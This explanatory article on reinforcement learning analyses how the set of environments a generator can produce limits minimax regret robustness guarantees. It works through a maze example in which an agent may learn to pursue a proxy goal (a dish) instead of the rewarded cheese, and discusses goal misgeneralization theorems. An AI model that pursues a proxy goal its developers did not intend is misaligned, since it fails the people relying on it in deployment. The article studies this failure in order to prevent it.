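# How the Range of Environments a Generator Can Produce Limits Robustness Guarantees

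## Training agents on generated environments

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Trial and error on real machines is slow and sometimes dangerous, so researchers commonly train the agent in a simulator, often using a program to generate large numbers of environments. They then want to know how badly the trained agent could perform in an environment it has not encountered. A robustness guarantee is a mathematical upper bound on the agent's shortfall in reward across every environment in a stated set, and that set depends largely on the program that generates the environments.

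### Policies, returns and levels

At each time step the agent observes its surroundings and picks an action. Its *policy*, written $\pi$, is the rule for picking: in each situation it gives every available action a probability. In deep reinforcement learning a neural network computes these probabilities, and training changes the network's weights. One run from start to finish is an *episode*. The *return* of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below 1, the return is

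$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t .$$

With $\gamma = 0.999$, a reward of 1 counts in full on the first step but for only about 0.905 a hundred steps later, so the agent has a mild incentive to collect rewards sooner.

For years, the standard tests of such agents were fixed environments, such as old Atari games whose levels never change. In *Increasing Generality in Machine Learning through Procedural Content Generation* (2019), Risi and Togelius warned that an agent trained on one of these games is liable to learn its particular levels and sequence of events. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Kirk, Zhang and colleagues describe policies that do badly after even slight changes to the environment. The usual remedy is to train on many environments. This requires a simulator with *free parameters*, which are quantities the programmer leaves open,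 such as the position of a wall or the friction of a floor.

Fixing all the free parameters gives one concrete environment, called a *level*. The word comes from games, but it also applies to a robot simulator with a particular friction and payload. More generally, Jiang (2023) points out in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* that every virtual environment is produced by a program, and that its free parameters are therefore whatever that program can vary.

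The *encoding* is the format used to write down a level, such as a list of numbers or a grid of tiles. The *level space*, $\Theta$, is the set of all levels that the encoding can express. A *generator* is a procedure that produces levels from $\Theta$, and a *level distribution*, $\Lambda$, gives the probability of each level. In Procgen, OpenAI's suite of generated games (2019), the encoding is a single number, the seed, which determines the level. In the Distracting Control Suite (2021), it is a vector of settings such as object colours and camera angle, which, unlike the seed, has a structure that a person can read and adjust.

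Write $V(\pi;\theta)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$. The *regret* of the policy in that level is the best achievable return minus the return that the policy gets:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

The expected regret on a level distribution $\Lambda$ is the average of $G(\pi;\theta)$ over levels drawn from $\Lambda$. Regret separates an agent's failures from a level's difficulty. If walls cut off a maze's exit, every policy earns 0, including the best one, so the regret is 0. If the exit is ten steps away and the agent never finds it, the regret is nearly 1.

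### Games, robots and environment design

*Procedural content generation* means making game levels, maps and characters by algorithm. Risi and Togelius trace its use in video games to *Beneath Apple Manor* (1978) and *Rogue* (1980), whose creators wrote a dungeon generator because they wanted their own game to surprise them. *Elite* (1984) used the technique to save space, regenerating thousands of planets from random seeds on a machine with 64 kilobytes of memory. Reinforcement learning researchers later adopted it to stop agents from memorising levels.

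*Domain randomization* comes from robotics, where it helps transfer what a system learns in simulation to a real machine. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) rendered table-top scenes with random textures, lights and camera positions, hoping that the real world would look like "just another variation". Their object detector, trained on simulated images, located real objects to within about 1.5 cm on average. In 2018, other groups extended the method to masses, friction and delays. In 2019, OpenAI widened the ranges as the policy improved, until a robot hand could manipulate a real Rubik's cube. He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, still list randomization among the main mechanisms for moving from simulation to reality, alongside better simulators and adaptation at deployment. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) applies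 the method outside robotics, to AI agents that call software tools, with noisy text and temporary interface errors in place of sensor noise and friction.

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) introduced *unsupervised environment design* (UED) in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. The developer supplies a simulator with free parameters, and an automatic teacher keeps adjusting them to suit the current agent. They argued that random sampling rarely produces anything as structured as a maze, while an adversary that minimizes the agent's return builds mazes that can't be solved. They therefore had the teacher look for levels with high regret, which are hard for the agent but solvable. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) treats domain randomization as the special case in which the teacher gets the same score for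 every level. Computing regret exactly requires the optimal policy, which is unknown in complex environments, so practical methods estimate regret. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that current estimates fail to identify challenging levels, and that the problem gets worse as environments grow.

In their standard forms, all of these methods start after a person has decided which quantities can vary in the simulator. A better teacher searches $\Theta$ more effectively but does not expand it.

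### A mouse, a cheese and a dish

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) provides a small example in which an agent controls a mouse in a 13-by-13 maze. The mouse moves one square at a time, and the agent sees the whole maze. The generator puts a wall on each square with probability 25%, then places the mouse, a piece of cheese and a dish on open squares. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese and nothing for reaching the dish. The episode ends when the mouse reaches either one, or after 128 steps.

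Generator A always puts the cheese and the dish on the same square, so the mouse collects both at once. Generator B places them independently.

An agent can learn from A to read a wall layout, find a route and, because of the discount factor, prefer the shortest one. An example shows what it cannot learn. The cheese is four squares to the right of the mouse in an open stretch of maze, and the dish is in one of three places: on the cheese, three squares to the left of the mouse, or two squares to the right, directly in the mouse's path to the cheese. Only the first placement matches the kind of level A produces. With $\gamma = 0.999$, reaching the cheese on step $d$ gives a return of $\gamma^{d-1}$, and four simple policies get the following returns.

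| Policy | Dish on the cheese (A) | Dish to the left (B) | Dish in the way (B) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go to the cheese, walking around a separate dish | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.995 |
| Go straight to the cheese and ignore the dish | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0 |
| Go to the dish | 0.997 | 0 | 0 |
| Go to the cheese if the dish is there too, otherwise pace back and forth | 0.997 | 0 | 0 |

The four policies tie in the first column and in every other level that A can produce, because they make the same moves in those levels. They therefore generate the same experience and rewards, so more training on A provides no evidence for choosing between them. An adversary that can pick only from A's levels does not help either, because all four policies have zero regret in every one of those levels. In the middle column, however, the dish-seeking policy has a regret of 0.997, close to the maximum of 1.

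The gap in the second row is subtler because the mouse has the right goal. It still fails when the dish blocks the direct route, since stepping onto the dish ends the episode and A never generates an environment where the mouse has to walk around one.

When two policies earn the same reward in training, the design of the network and the format of its input determine which one the agent learns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used this to encourage a policy that relies on the dish. Their agent receives the maze as a stack of binary grids, with one grid for the cheese and, in the main experiments, six identical grids for the dish. They modelled the task on an earlier maze by Langosco and colleagues (2022), who rewarded agents for reaching a yellow diamond and intended them to learn the shape. When the agents then had to choose between a red diamond and a yellow line, they tended to go for the yellow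 line.

Generator B's levels distinguish seeking the cheese from seeking the dish, because the episode ends without reward if the mouse reaches a dish that is apart from the cheese. B also produces levels like A's, in which the cheese and the dish share a square. A typical maze has about 127 open squares, so this happens roughly once in 126 levels.

### Expressible, reached and deployment levels

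"The environment" can mean the levels that the encoding can express, the levels that training reaches, or the levels that the agent meets in deployment. Saying that the trouble with A is that "the environment" never separates the cheese from the dish conflates these three sets.

A three-position encoding of a maze stores the wall layout and separate coordinates for the mouse, the cheese and the dish. A two-position encoding stores the wall layout, the mouse's position and one shared square for the cheese and dish. Generator A can use either encoding, and the training logs would look identical. With the three-position encoding, $\Theta$ includes levels where the cheese and dish are on different squares, but A never samples them. Changing the sampling rule could produce these levels, and so could a search procedure that moves the cheese in one of A's levels. With the two-position encoding,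 no sampling rule, edit or adversary can produce them unless someone changes the encoding.

A grid of 169 squares allows $2^{169}$ wall layouts, about $7.5 \times 10^{50}$, and both encodings contain all of them. Yet the two-position encoding lacks the one variation that would distinguish a mouse that seeks cheese from one that seeks the dish. *Expressiveness*, in the sense that matters for robustness, is the amount of relevant variation that an encoding can represent, and a count of levels does not measure it.

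Training always reaches only a tiny part of a level space like this. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues sampled levels at random, they trained for 200 million steps and drew 256 new levels every 32,768 steps, or about 1.6 million levels in total. For wall layouts this hardly matters, because the network generalizes from the layouts it has seen to similar ones; the trained agents also did well on newly generated levels in which the two objects shared a square. Unreached levels cause trouble when they require different behaviour, and such levels can be a small part of $\Theta$. Mead and colleagues identify this situation, in which a few parameter settings require a much more complex policy, as particularly difficult for automatic curricula.

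Deployment levels are whatever the agent meets in use, regardless of the encoding or the training run. Dennis and colleagues doubt that a developer could list all the relevant cases in advance. If the cheese and the dish are in different places at deployment, the shift is within the level space under the three-position encoding but outside it under the two-position encoding. A larger maze, a moving dish or a slippery floor is outside both level spaces.

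Benchmarks mostly test the milder kind of shift. Procgen's standard procedure is to train on 200 levels and test on the full distribution, so the test levels are new to the agent but come from the same generator. Kirk and colleagues find that almost all benchmarks share this structure, in that training and testing use different distributions over the same collection of levels. A good score on such a test is evidence only about levels in that collection, including those the agent did not train on.

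Tobin and colleagues listed bending parts, play in the gears, wear and fluid flow among the physical effects that simulators did not capture in 2017. If no setting of a simulator's parameters reproduces an effect, randomizing those parameters will not produce it either. Randomizing the dynamics was not enough for a four-legged robot from 2018 cited by He and Xu. Its builders first had to improve the simulator's model of the motors and then randomize what remained uncertain.

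Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a theorem about minimax regret policies, which are policies whose worst regret over the level space is as small as possible. The theorem covers any shift within the specified level space. They also assume that training can use the revealing levels once these have been identified. Under the two-position encoding, a dish-seeking mouse is a perfect minimax regret policy, since its regret is zero in every level of $\Theta$. The guarantee holds for that mouse, but the mouse will still walk to an empty dish when someone puts the cheese elsewhere. A bound on regret is therefore of little use to people deploying an agent unless they know which deployment levels the guarantee covers.

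## What a minimax regret guarantee covers

A minimax regret policy solves

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\theta\in\Theta}\, G(\pi;\theta).$$

The inner maximum is a policy's regret in its worst level, and the outer minimum selects the policy for which that regret is smallest. The result is the minimax regret value, $v(\Theta)$. The selected policy has regret of at most $v(\Theta)$ in every level of $\Theta$, and so on average under any distribution over those levels. The formula does not include levels outside $\Theta$. Dennis and colleagues trace the rule to Leonard Savage, who proposed it in 1951, and place it among the rules for "decisions under ignorance", where the possible states of the world are known but their probabilities are not.

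### How a game produces the guarantee

Nobody can compute the inner maximum by checking $10^{50}$ mazes one by one, so UED turns the formula into a game. A teacher picks levels that raise the student's regret, and the student adjusts its policy to lower it. The two are in a *Nash equilibrium* when neither can do better by changing its own choice alone. If the game is finite and one player's gain is always the other's loss, the minimax theorem implies that the student's equilibrium policy is a minimax regret policy.

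The teacher does not know the optimal policy, so Dennis and colleagues train a second agent, the *antagonist*, to stand in for it. The teacher's score is the antagonist's return minus the student's. They prove that the student has a minimax regret policy if all three players are in a Nash equilibrium and the antagonist and teacher jointly best respond to the student. The proof merges the antagonist and teacher into one player, who picks a level and a policy for it. This player's best response is the level where the student's regret is highest, with an optimal policy for that level. The merged game has two players with opposite interests, so the minimax theorem applies.

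The mouse and cheese example shows why the teacher and antagonist must reply jointly. Suppose $\Theta$ contains levels where the dish and the cheese are apart, but the teacher always puts the cheese on the dish. The student and the antagonist both go to the dish. If the teacher alone moves the cheese away, both agents still earn the same return, so the teacher's score stays at zero. If the antagonist alone switches to seeking the cheese, nothing changes, because the cheese is on the dish. The student can't improve either, because it already plays perfectly in the levels it gets. This is a Nash equilibrium, yet the student's worst regret over $\Theta$ is about 0.997. Without the joint condition, Dennis and colleagues prove only that the student does at least as well as the antagonist in every level, which doesn't rule out high regret when the antagonist also seeks the dish.

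The result depends on some further assumptions:

- Training reaches an equilibrium. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that learning with several agents may never converge. In a car-racing simulator, Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, found that after five million steps the student still could not drive simple round tracks that the antagonist found easy. They improved matters by, among other things, having the student imitate the antagonist, but this does not prove convergence.
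- The sets of levels, states and actions are finite, which ensures that an equilibrium exists. For continuous parameters such as friction, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, point out that the theory needs some other condition to ensure this.
- Every training level comes from a teacher that maximizes regret. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) analyses a student with two teachers. If only a fraction $p$ of the levels comes from the regret-maximizing one, the student's equilibrium regret can exceed the minimum by almost $B(1-p)/2$, where $B$ is the cost of a wrong choice in its example. If both teachers maximize regret, the minimax result holds again.

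Low regret alone does not guarantee that the agent completes its task, so Dennis and colleagues add a condition on the rewards. Returns must fall into a success band and a failure band, each narrower than the gap between them, and a single policy must exist that succeeds in every level where success is possible. Every minimax regret policy then also succeeds in all of those levels. The mouse's maze meets this condition. Reaching the cheese on the last permitted step returns $0.999^{127}\approx 0.88$, so successes return between 0.88 and 1, and failures return 0.

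### Worst-case return and average return

A simpler way to prepare for the worst is to maximize the lowest return over $\Theta$. This fails if $\Theta$ contains even one unsolvable level. If walls cut off the cheese in one maze, every policy's lowest return is 0, and a mouse that never moves ties with one that solves all the other mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this objective in a variant of the maze where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. About 18% of the randomly generated mazes were unsolvable. For most training distributions, a teacher that selected levels with low returns filled about 80% of its store with unsolvable mazes, and its students did badly even in ordinary mazes.

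The objective can fail in solvable levels too. In an example from Dennis and colleagues, a policy that earns 0 in both of two levels ranks above one that earns 100 in the first and −1 in the second. Regret avoids both problems because it compares the agent's return with the best return achievable in each level.

Maximizing average return has a different weakness. Dennis and colleagues describe five levels and six policies. One policy earns 75 in every level. Each of the other five earns 100 in four levels and 0 in the remaining one, which is different for each policy. If all levels are equally likely, these five risky policies average 80, so training for average return selects one of them over the safe policy. Their worst-case regret is 100, compared with 25 for the safe policy.

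The example also shows that the theorem about success requires a policy's outcome in a level to be deterministic. An agent that picks one of the five risky policies at random averages 80 in every level, so its worst expected regret is only 20, but it still fails one time in five.

### Proxy goals and rare levels

An average can hide a wrong goal, just as it can hide poor performance on a level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues distinguish the *true goal*, which the developer rewards, from a *proxy goal*, such as reaching the dish. Most training levels are *harmless*, meaning that every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. In a *revealing* level (their term is "distinguishing"), some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best true return by more than a constant $C$. Revealing levels make up a fraction $\alpha$ of training levels and a larger fraction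 $\beta$ of deployment levels, and all other levels are harmless. Returns lie between 0 and 1. Training finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, but the developer can't control which one.

Their Theorem 1 covers training that maximizes average return, as in domain randomization. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, there is a policy that counts as approximately optimal in training, pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment, and loses more than $\beta C$ of the true return there on average. The proof constructs a policy that pursues the proxy in every level, in a way that loses more than $C$ in revealing levels and nothing in the others. A fraction $\alpha$ of training levels are revealing, and the policy can lose at most 1 in each, so its average training loss is at most $\alpha$, which is within the tolerance $\varepsilon$. In deployment, a fraction $\beta$ of levels are revealing, so its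 average loss is more than $\beta C$.

Suppose that the dish is apart from the cheese in one training level in 1,000, and that training stops within 0.01 of the optimum. A mouse that seeks the dish loses at most 0.001 on average, which is within that tolerance. If the dish is always apart from the cheese in deployment, the same mouse can lose nearly all the available reward.

Theorem 1 shows only that this outcome is possible, because it does not model which of the qualifying policies a neural network tends to learn. However, if revealing levels make up a fraction $\alpha$ of training and the average regret in training is at most $\varepsilon$, the average regret on the revealing levels is at most $\varepsilon/\alpha$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, this bound is 0.1 when revealing levels make up 10% of training, but 1 when they make up 1%, which rules out nothing.

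Theorem 2 replaces the average with the worst case. A policy whose worst regret is within $\varepsilon$ of $v(\Theta)$ is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best return on *every* deployment distribution over $\Theta$, however rare the revealing levels were in the original training distribution. The proof is brief:

$$G(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}})\;\le\;\max_{\theta\in\Theta}G(\pi;\theta)\;\le\; v(\Theta)+\varepsilon\;=\;\varepsilon .$$

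The first step holds because an average over levels cannot exceed the maximum, and the second because the policy is approximately minimax regret. The last step uses $v(\Theta)=0$. The policy in this theorem takes the level as an input, so it can act optimally in each level separately. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best on every distribution over $\Theta$ is an approximate minimax regret policy.

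The theorem assumes an adversary that finds the worst distribution exactly. If the adversary's choice always has a regret within $\eta$ of the worst, the guarantee weakens to $\varepsilon+\eta$. For example, an adversary that is off by 0.05 turns a bound of 0.01 into 0.06. An adversary that never finds a level with the dish apart from the cheese can be off by 0.997 when the student seeks the dish, and the bound then guarantees nothing. Whether real search methods find such levels must be tested empirically, and depends on how rare the levels are and how the search moves through $\Theta$.

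Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is correct in revealing levels and that training can use those levels, but they do not require the developer to know the proxy goal or to know in advance which levels are revealing. They support the assumption about training by pointing to the wide range of situations that simulators and learned world models can now produce. They concede that if no level available before deployment is revealing, a developer may need another approach, such as letting the agent ask an expert for help. A developer who has only the two-position encoding of the maze has no revealing levels available.

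### Policies that no training objective can separate

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes minimax regret as reducing the agent's largest regret "across all possible environments". In the theorems, the possible environments are the members of $\Theta$, so the dish-seeking mouse satisfies Theorem 2 with $\varepsilon=0$ under the two-position encoding.

The four mouse policies that tie on generator A illustrate a limit that applies to any level space. If two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, choose each action with the same probability after every history of observations and actions that $\pi$ can encounter in $\Theta$, they produce the same distribution over whole episodes, including the rewards, in every level of $\Theta$. The proof is by induction. Both policies begin a given level in the same way, and if they have the same distribution over histories up to some step, they act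 alike at that step and the level responds alike, so they also have the same distribution one step later. Any objective that depends only on those episodes therefore gives both policies the same score, including average return, worst-case return, minimax regret and any measure of how much the agent is learning. The two policies can still differ in any way on histories that arise only outside $\Theta$.

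Suppose a second developer wants the mouse to reach the dish and rewards it for doing so, but otherwise uses generator A and the same code as the developer who rewards the cheese. Both training runs produce the same observations and rewards, so they lead to the same policy, or to the same distribution over policies if training is random. Now suppose the mouse is in an open stretch of maze, with the cheese four squares to its left and the dish four squares to its right. If the mouse reaches the cheese with probability $p$, the first developer's regret is at least $0.997(1-p)$ and the second's is at least $0.997p$. One of them therefore has a regret of at least 0.498, whatever the training method.

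The network's design and input format do break ties between policies, as the redundant dish grids showed. But they break them the same way for both developers, so they help only the developer whose intention happens to match. To do better, a developer needs a larger $\Theta$ or information that $\Theta$ does not contain.

### Levels close to the level space

The indistinguishability argument allows policies to differ arbitrarily outside $\Theta$, but the behavior of real policies often changes gradually as the environment changes. If a robot trains on floor frictions from 0.5 to 1.0, few engineers would expect it to fail at 0.48. A bound that reflects this expectation requires a distance $d$ that is also defined for levels outside $\Theta$, and two continuity assumptions.

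A function is *Lipschitz* with constant $L$ if its value changes by at most $L$ times the distance between two points. Write $V^*(\theta)$ for the best achievable return in level $\theta$. Assume that $V^*$ is Lipschitz with constant $L_1$, and that the trained policy's own return, $V(\pi;\theta)$, is Lipschitz with constant $L_2$. Then for a level $\theta'$ outside $\Theta$ and any level $\theta$ inside it,

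$$
\begin{aligned}
G(\pi;\theta') &= V^*(\theta')-V(\pi;\theta')\\
&\le \big[V^*(\theta)+L_1 d(\theta,\theta')\big]-\big[V(\pi;\theta)-L_2 d(\theta,\theta')\big]\\
&= G(\pi;\theta)+(L_1+L_2)\,d(\theta,\theta').
\end{aligned}
$$

Choosing $\theta$ as the nearest level in $\Theta$ gives

$$G(\pi;\theta')\;\le\;\max_{\theta\in\Theta}G(\pi;\theta)+(L_1+L_2)\,d(\theta',\Theta).$$

Suppose the robot's worst regret in training is 0.05, with $L_1=0.5$ and $L_2=1.5$ per unit of friction. At a friction of 0.48, its regret is at most $0.05+2\times 0.02=0.09$. On ice, with a friction of 0.1, the bound is 0.85, which is nearly useless if returns lie between 0 and 1.

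Published results give constants of this kind, but they are often large. *Block Contextual MDPs for Continual Learning* (2021) proves that the optimal value is Lipschitz with constant $1/(1-\gamma)$, with respect to a distance between tasks that it defines for the purpose. With $\gamma=0.999$ the constant is 1,000, so a distance of 0.001 allows the value to change by 1. *Lipschitz Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves a related form of continuity for the two quantities in the bound, the optimal value and the value of any fixed policy. It also notes that estimating its distance between two environments can be as hard as solving both.

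For a fixed policy, *Stepsize Learning for Policy Gradient Methods in Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (2023) uses the condition

$$\gamma L_P(1+L_\pi)<1 .$$

Here $L_P$ measures how much one step of the environment can magnify a small difference in the state or action, and $L_\pi$ measures how sharply the policy's choice changes with the state. If $\gamma=0.999$ and $L_\pi=1$, $L_P$ has to be below about 0.5, so every step must roughly halve any small difference, which happens in few tasks with long episodes. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a system that violates it may still be smooth. *DeepMDP* (2019), which relies on a similar restriction, says that a more general framework for understanding Lipschitz value functions is still lacking.

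Continuity is most plausible when a physical quantity such as friction or payload changes slightly, the episode is short, rewards accumulate steadily and the policy responds gradually. It is least plausible near a threshold, such as the point where a robot tips over or a gripper loses contact. In the maze, moving the dish one square away from the cheese can cause a similarly abrupt change. The dish-seeking policy's return falls from 0.997 to 0, while in an open stretch the best possible return falls by at most about 0.002, because the mouse may have to walk around the dish. $L_2$ is therefore at least 0.997 per square, so the bound does not rule out total failure even one square outside the two-position level space.

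$L_2$ also depends on what the policy does outside $\Theta$, so episodes inside $\Theta$ cannot establish it. The cheese-seeking and dish-seeking mice have the same returns in every two-position level but very different values of $L_2$. Anyone who uses the bound is therefore making an assumption about the trained network that needs other evidence, such as tests in levels outside $\Theta$.

### What enlarging the level space changes

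A developer who doubts that the policy extrapolates well can add levels to $\Theta$. Let $\Theta^+$ be a larger level space that contains $\Theta$. For any given policy, the worst regret over $\Theta^+$ is at least the worst regret over $\Theta$, because the maximum runs over more levels. Since this is true of every policy, it is also true of the smallest worst regret:

$$v(\Theta)\le v(\Theta^+).$$

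Enlarging the level space therefore never lowers the minimax regret value, but it can leave it unchanged. For example, if the policy sees the level and can be any function of it, it can act optimally in every level, so $v(\Theta)$ and $v(\Theta^+)$ are both zero. A real network has limited size and may not be able to act optimally in every level, and a larger space is generally harder to search and learn.

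The mouse's minimax regret is zero under both the two-position and the three-position encoding, but the levels added by the three-position encoding make the guarantee stronger by restricting which policies attain that value. Both the dish-seeking and the cheese-seeking mouse attain it under the two-position encoding. To attain it under the three-position encoding, a policy must take a shortest route to the cheese that avoids any separate dish, wherever such a route exists.

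For the same reason, a low minimax regret value is not evidence of a good generator. A level space that contains a single maze also has a minimax regret of zero, which an agent can attain by memorizing one route.

### Levels that look the same to the agent

The minimax regret value can rise above zero when the agent cannot tell which level it is in, for example because its camera doesn't show how slippery the ground is. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* gives a minimal case with two levels, where the right choice in one has regret $B$ in the other. No policy has a worst-case regret below $B/2$, and an agent that picks between the two choices with equal probability achieves this bound. Regret that no policy can avoid is called *irreducible*, and the lowest worst-case regret that any policy can achieve is called the *regret floor*. With only one of these levels, the minimax regret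 value is 0, and adding the other raises it to $B/2$.

A regret floor in some levels can also undermine the guarantee in levels without one. Beukman and colleagues describe a level space with two types of maze. In a T-maze, the agent turns left or right without seeing where the goal is, and gets +1 for the right choice and −1 for the wrong one. The best possible return is 1 and a coin toss has an expected return of 0, so its regret is 1, and no policy can guarantee less. The other levels are ordinary mazes that the agent can learn to solve. Reaching the goal in these earns a return of 0.9, so even an agent that never reaches it has a regret of at most 0.9, which is within the guaranteed bound of 1.

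A policy that tosses a coin in the T-mazes and fails in every ordinary maze therefore has a worst-case regret of 1, the lowest possible, which makes it a minimax regret policy. At equilibrium, the teacher samples each of the two T-mazes half the time and never samples an ordinary maze. The student then has no opportunity to improve, which Beukman and colleagues call *regret stagnation*.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues adjust their theorem for agents that do not see the whole level. The agent's shortfall in deployment is then at most $\varepsilon+g$, where $g$ is the floor for $\Theta$ minus the lowest average regret that any policy can achieve on the deployment distribution. If deployment consists of ordinary mazes that one policy can solve perfectly, $g=1-0=1$. This exceeds the reward available in any of those mazes, so the guarantee rules out no policy, even though every deployment level is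 in $\Theta$.

Beukman and colleagues propose a stricter objective, *Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret*, which solves a series of games:

1. Find an equilibrium of the minimax regret game over the whole of $\Theta$, and note which levels the teacher samples.
2. Freeze the policy's behaviour on every history that it can encounter in those levels, and remove the levels from the teacher's options.
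3. Solve the game again for the remaining levels, changing the policy only on histories that are not frozen.
4. Repeat until the teacher has sampled every level.

They prove that each round keeps the worst regret over $\Theta$ at its minimum, preserves the regret in levels from earlier rounds, and never increases the worst regret in the levels that remain. In their example, the agent keeps guessing at random in the T-mazes and then learns to solve the ordinary mazes.

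Beukman and colleagues show that requiring a minimax regret policy after every history can break the overall guarantee. In their counterexample, the agent sees a signal that identifies the level correctly 99% of the time, then bets $100 on which of two levels it is in. An agent that always trusts the signal has a regret of 2 in either level. But both levels are still possible after the signal arrives, so minimizing the worst regret from that point on means tossing a coin, which gives a worst regret of 100 in the game as a whole. Freezing the earlier behaviour prevents this problem.

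They tested their training method, ReMiDi, in a game with 64 levers, one of which is correct. When the correct lever was hidden, they multiplied the rewards of +1 and −1 by ten. Guessing then has an expected regret of about 19.7, while regret is at most 2 when the correct lever is visible. An existing method, which replays high-regret levels, trained almost exclusively on levels where the correct lever was hidden and failed when it was visible. ReMiDi did as well as that method when the lever was hidden, and always pulled the correct lever when it was visible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues have since suggested a similar refinement as a way to close the gap $g$ in their own theorem.

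The theory behind the refined objective requires a finite level space and an equilibrium in every round. There could be as many rounds as there are levels, but the experiments used at most four rounds. ReMiDi also has to determine which histories the earlier levels can produce. Beukman and colleagues note that irreducible regret had not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because a single policy could do well on all of their levels.

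Every round still takes its levels from $\Theta$, so under the two-position encoding the dish-seeking mouse satisfies the stricter objective too.

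## How levels are encoded and what each encoding leaves out

The three-position encoding of the maze has only one more pair of coordinates than the two-position encoding, but a guarantee can rule out the dish-seeking mouse only if that pair is included. Most encodings involve choices like this, and many of them look harmless. A programmer may pick a short list of numbers because it is easy to sample and edit, or a grid because it suits the agent's network. Anything the format cannot represent is then the same in every level.

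### Numbers, grids, curves and seeds

The simplest encoding is a short list of numbers, each with its own range. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) uses one to train simulated four-legged robots. Eight numbers describe the terrain: the slope (between −20° and +18°), the height and width of stairs, the height and wavelength of smooth bumps, the width of trenches, and the height and size of blocks. A random seed determines the details, such as which blocks are high. The program combines the numbers and the seed's details into a map with one ground height for each point, so no level contains an overhang or a loose stone.

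The ranges limit trenches to a width of 6 cm for a robot of the reference size. The geometry also limits how the robot approaches obstacles. Slopes and stairs form rings around a flat disc where the robot starts, so the level doesn't depend on the robot's heading. A robot that walks straight outwards therefore meets every staircase head-on, and it has to turn before it can walk along the side of a slope.

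Ranges also depend on the agent the designer had in mind. Gilewicz and colleagues tuned theirs on one robot, W01-TEK, so that random levels would be neither trivial nor mostly unsolvable. They then scaled the terrain to the size of four other robots. At full difficulty, with the best training method, W01-TEK solved 43% of random levels and the Unitree Go1 solved 19%, but none of the other three solved more than 5%. These results don't show whether the unsolved levels were physically impossible for those robots or just too hard to learn.

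The robots were also tested on structured terrain that no method had trained on, such as staircases, trenches and waves. With a robot called Barkour, two training methods solved almost the same share of easier random levels (59.0% and 60.1%), but 30.1% and 42.8% of the structured terrain. Both methods used the same encoding, so the score on random levels poorly predicted performance on the structured terrain, even though that terrain largely resembled the encoding's own features.

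In a *tile grid*, each cell holds one of a few symbols, and the simulator applies the same movement rules to every grid. The mouse's maze is an example. In Minigrid, a widely used family of grid tasks, a level also specifies the agent's start, its target and the positions of the blocks, as *Towards Agent-based Test Support Systems* (2025) describes.

A 13-by-13 maze has $2^{169}$ possible wall layouts, about $7.5\times10^{50}$, but none contains a moving obstacle, because each cell records only whether there is a wall. Enlarging the grid to 14 by 14 adds 27 cells and multiplies the number of layouts by $2^{27}$, about 134 million, but still allows no moving obstacles. Keeping the 13-by-13 grid and adding one optional guard, which starts on any square and patrols in one of four directions, multiplies the number of levels by at most $169\times4+1=677$. The guard changes what the mouse has to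 learn more than the larger grid does, because the mouse can plan a route through a static maze on the first step and follow it without looking again, but with a guard it sometimes has to wait.

Car-racing simulators often store a track as a curve defined by an ordered list of control points. A *Bézier curve* bends towards each point without necessarily touching it, and the program lays a road of fixed width along the curve. A closed track with 12 control points is stored as 24 numbers, two coordinates per point. A straight line can't cross a Bézier curve more often than it crosses the polygon that joins the control points, and it crosses a 12-sided polygon at most 12 times. This encoding therefore can't represent a track with 14 parallel straights joined by hairpin bends, because a line drawn across the straights would cross the road at least 14 times. Road width and grip also stay constant,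 and there are no other cars, unless the designer adds parameters for them.

A *random seed*, as in Procgen, starts a random-number generator, and a fixed program uses the generator's output to decide, for example, where to place platforms and enemies. Neighbouring seeds usually give unrelated levels, so a search procedure can't make a small edit to a level by changing its seed slightly. There can't be more levels than seeds. A 32-bit seed has about 4.3 billion values, so a program that drew 13-by-13 mazes from such seeds could produce at most about one in $10^{41}$ of the possible layouts. This would matter little if those mazes were varied enough for the agent to generalize. The program is a more serious limit, because no seed can produce an object that the program has no instructions for placing.

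### Four kinds of omission

The things an encoding leaves out fall into four kinds, depending on what a developer would have to change to include them. The maze has an example of each.

| Omission | Example in the mouse's maze | Change needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A factor that never varies | There is always exactly one dish | Turn the constant into a parameter |
| Two factors that always vary together | The cheese and the dish share a square (two-position encoding) | Give each factor its own parameter |
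| A limit on size or resolution | The maze is 13 squares wide | Raise the limit, and often change the agent's input format |
| A rule or object that does not exist | Nothing moves except the mouse | Write new simulator code |

The difference between a constant and a missing rule is in the code. If a simulator calculates grip from a friction coefficient fixed at 0.8, a developer can vary that coefficient, but if it moves the robot without calculating friction, there is no number to vary.

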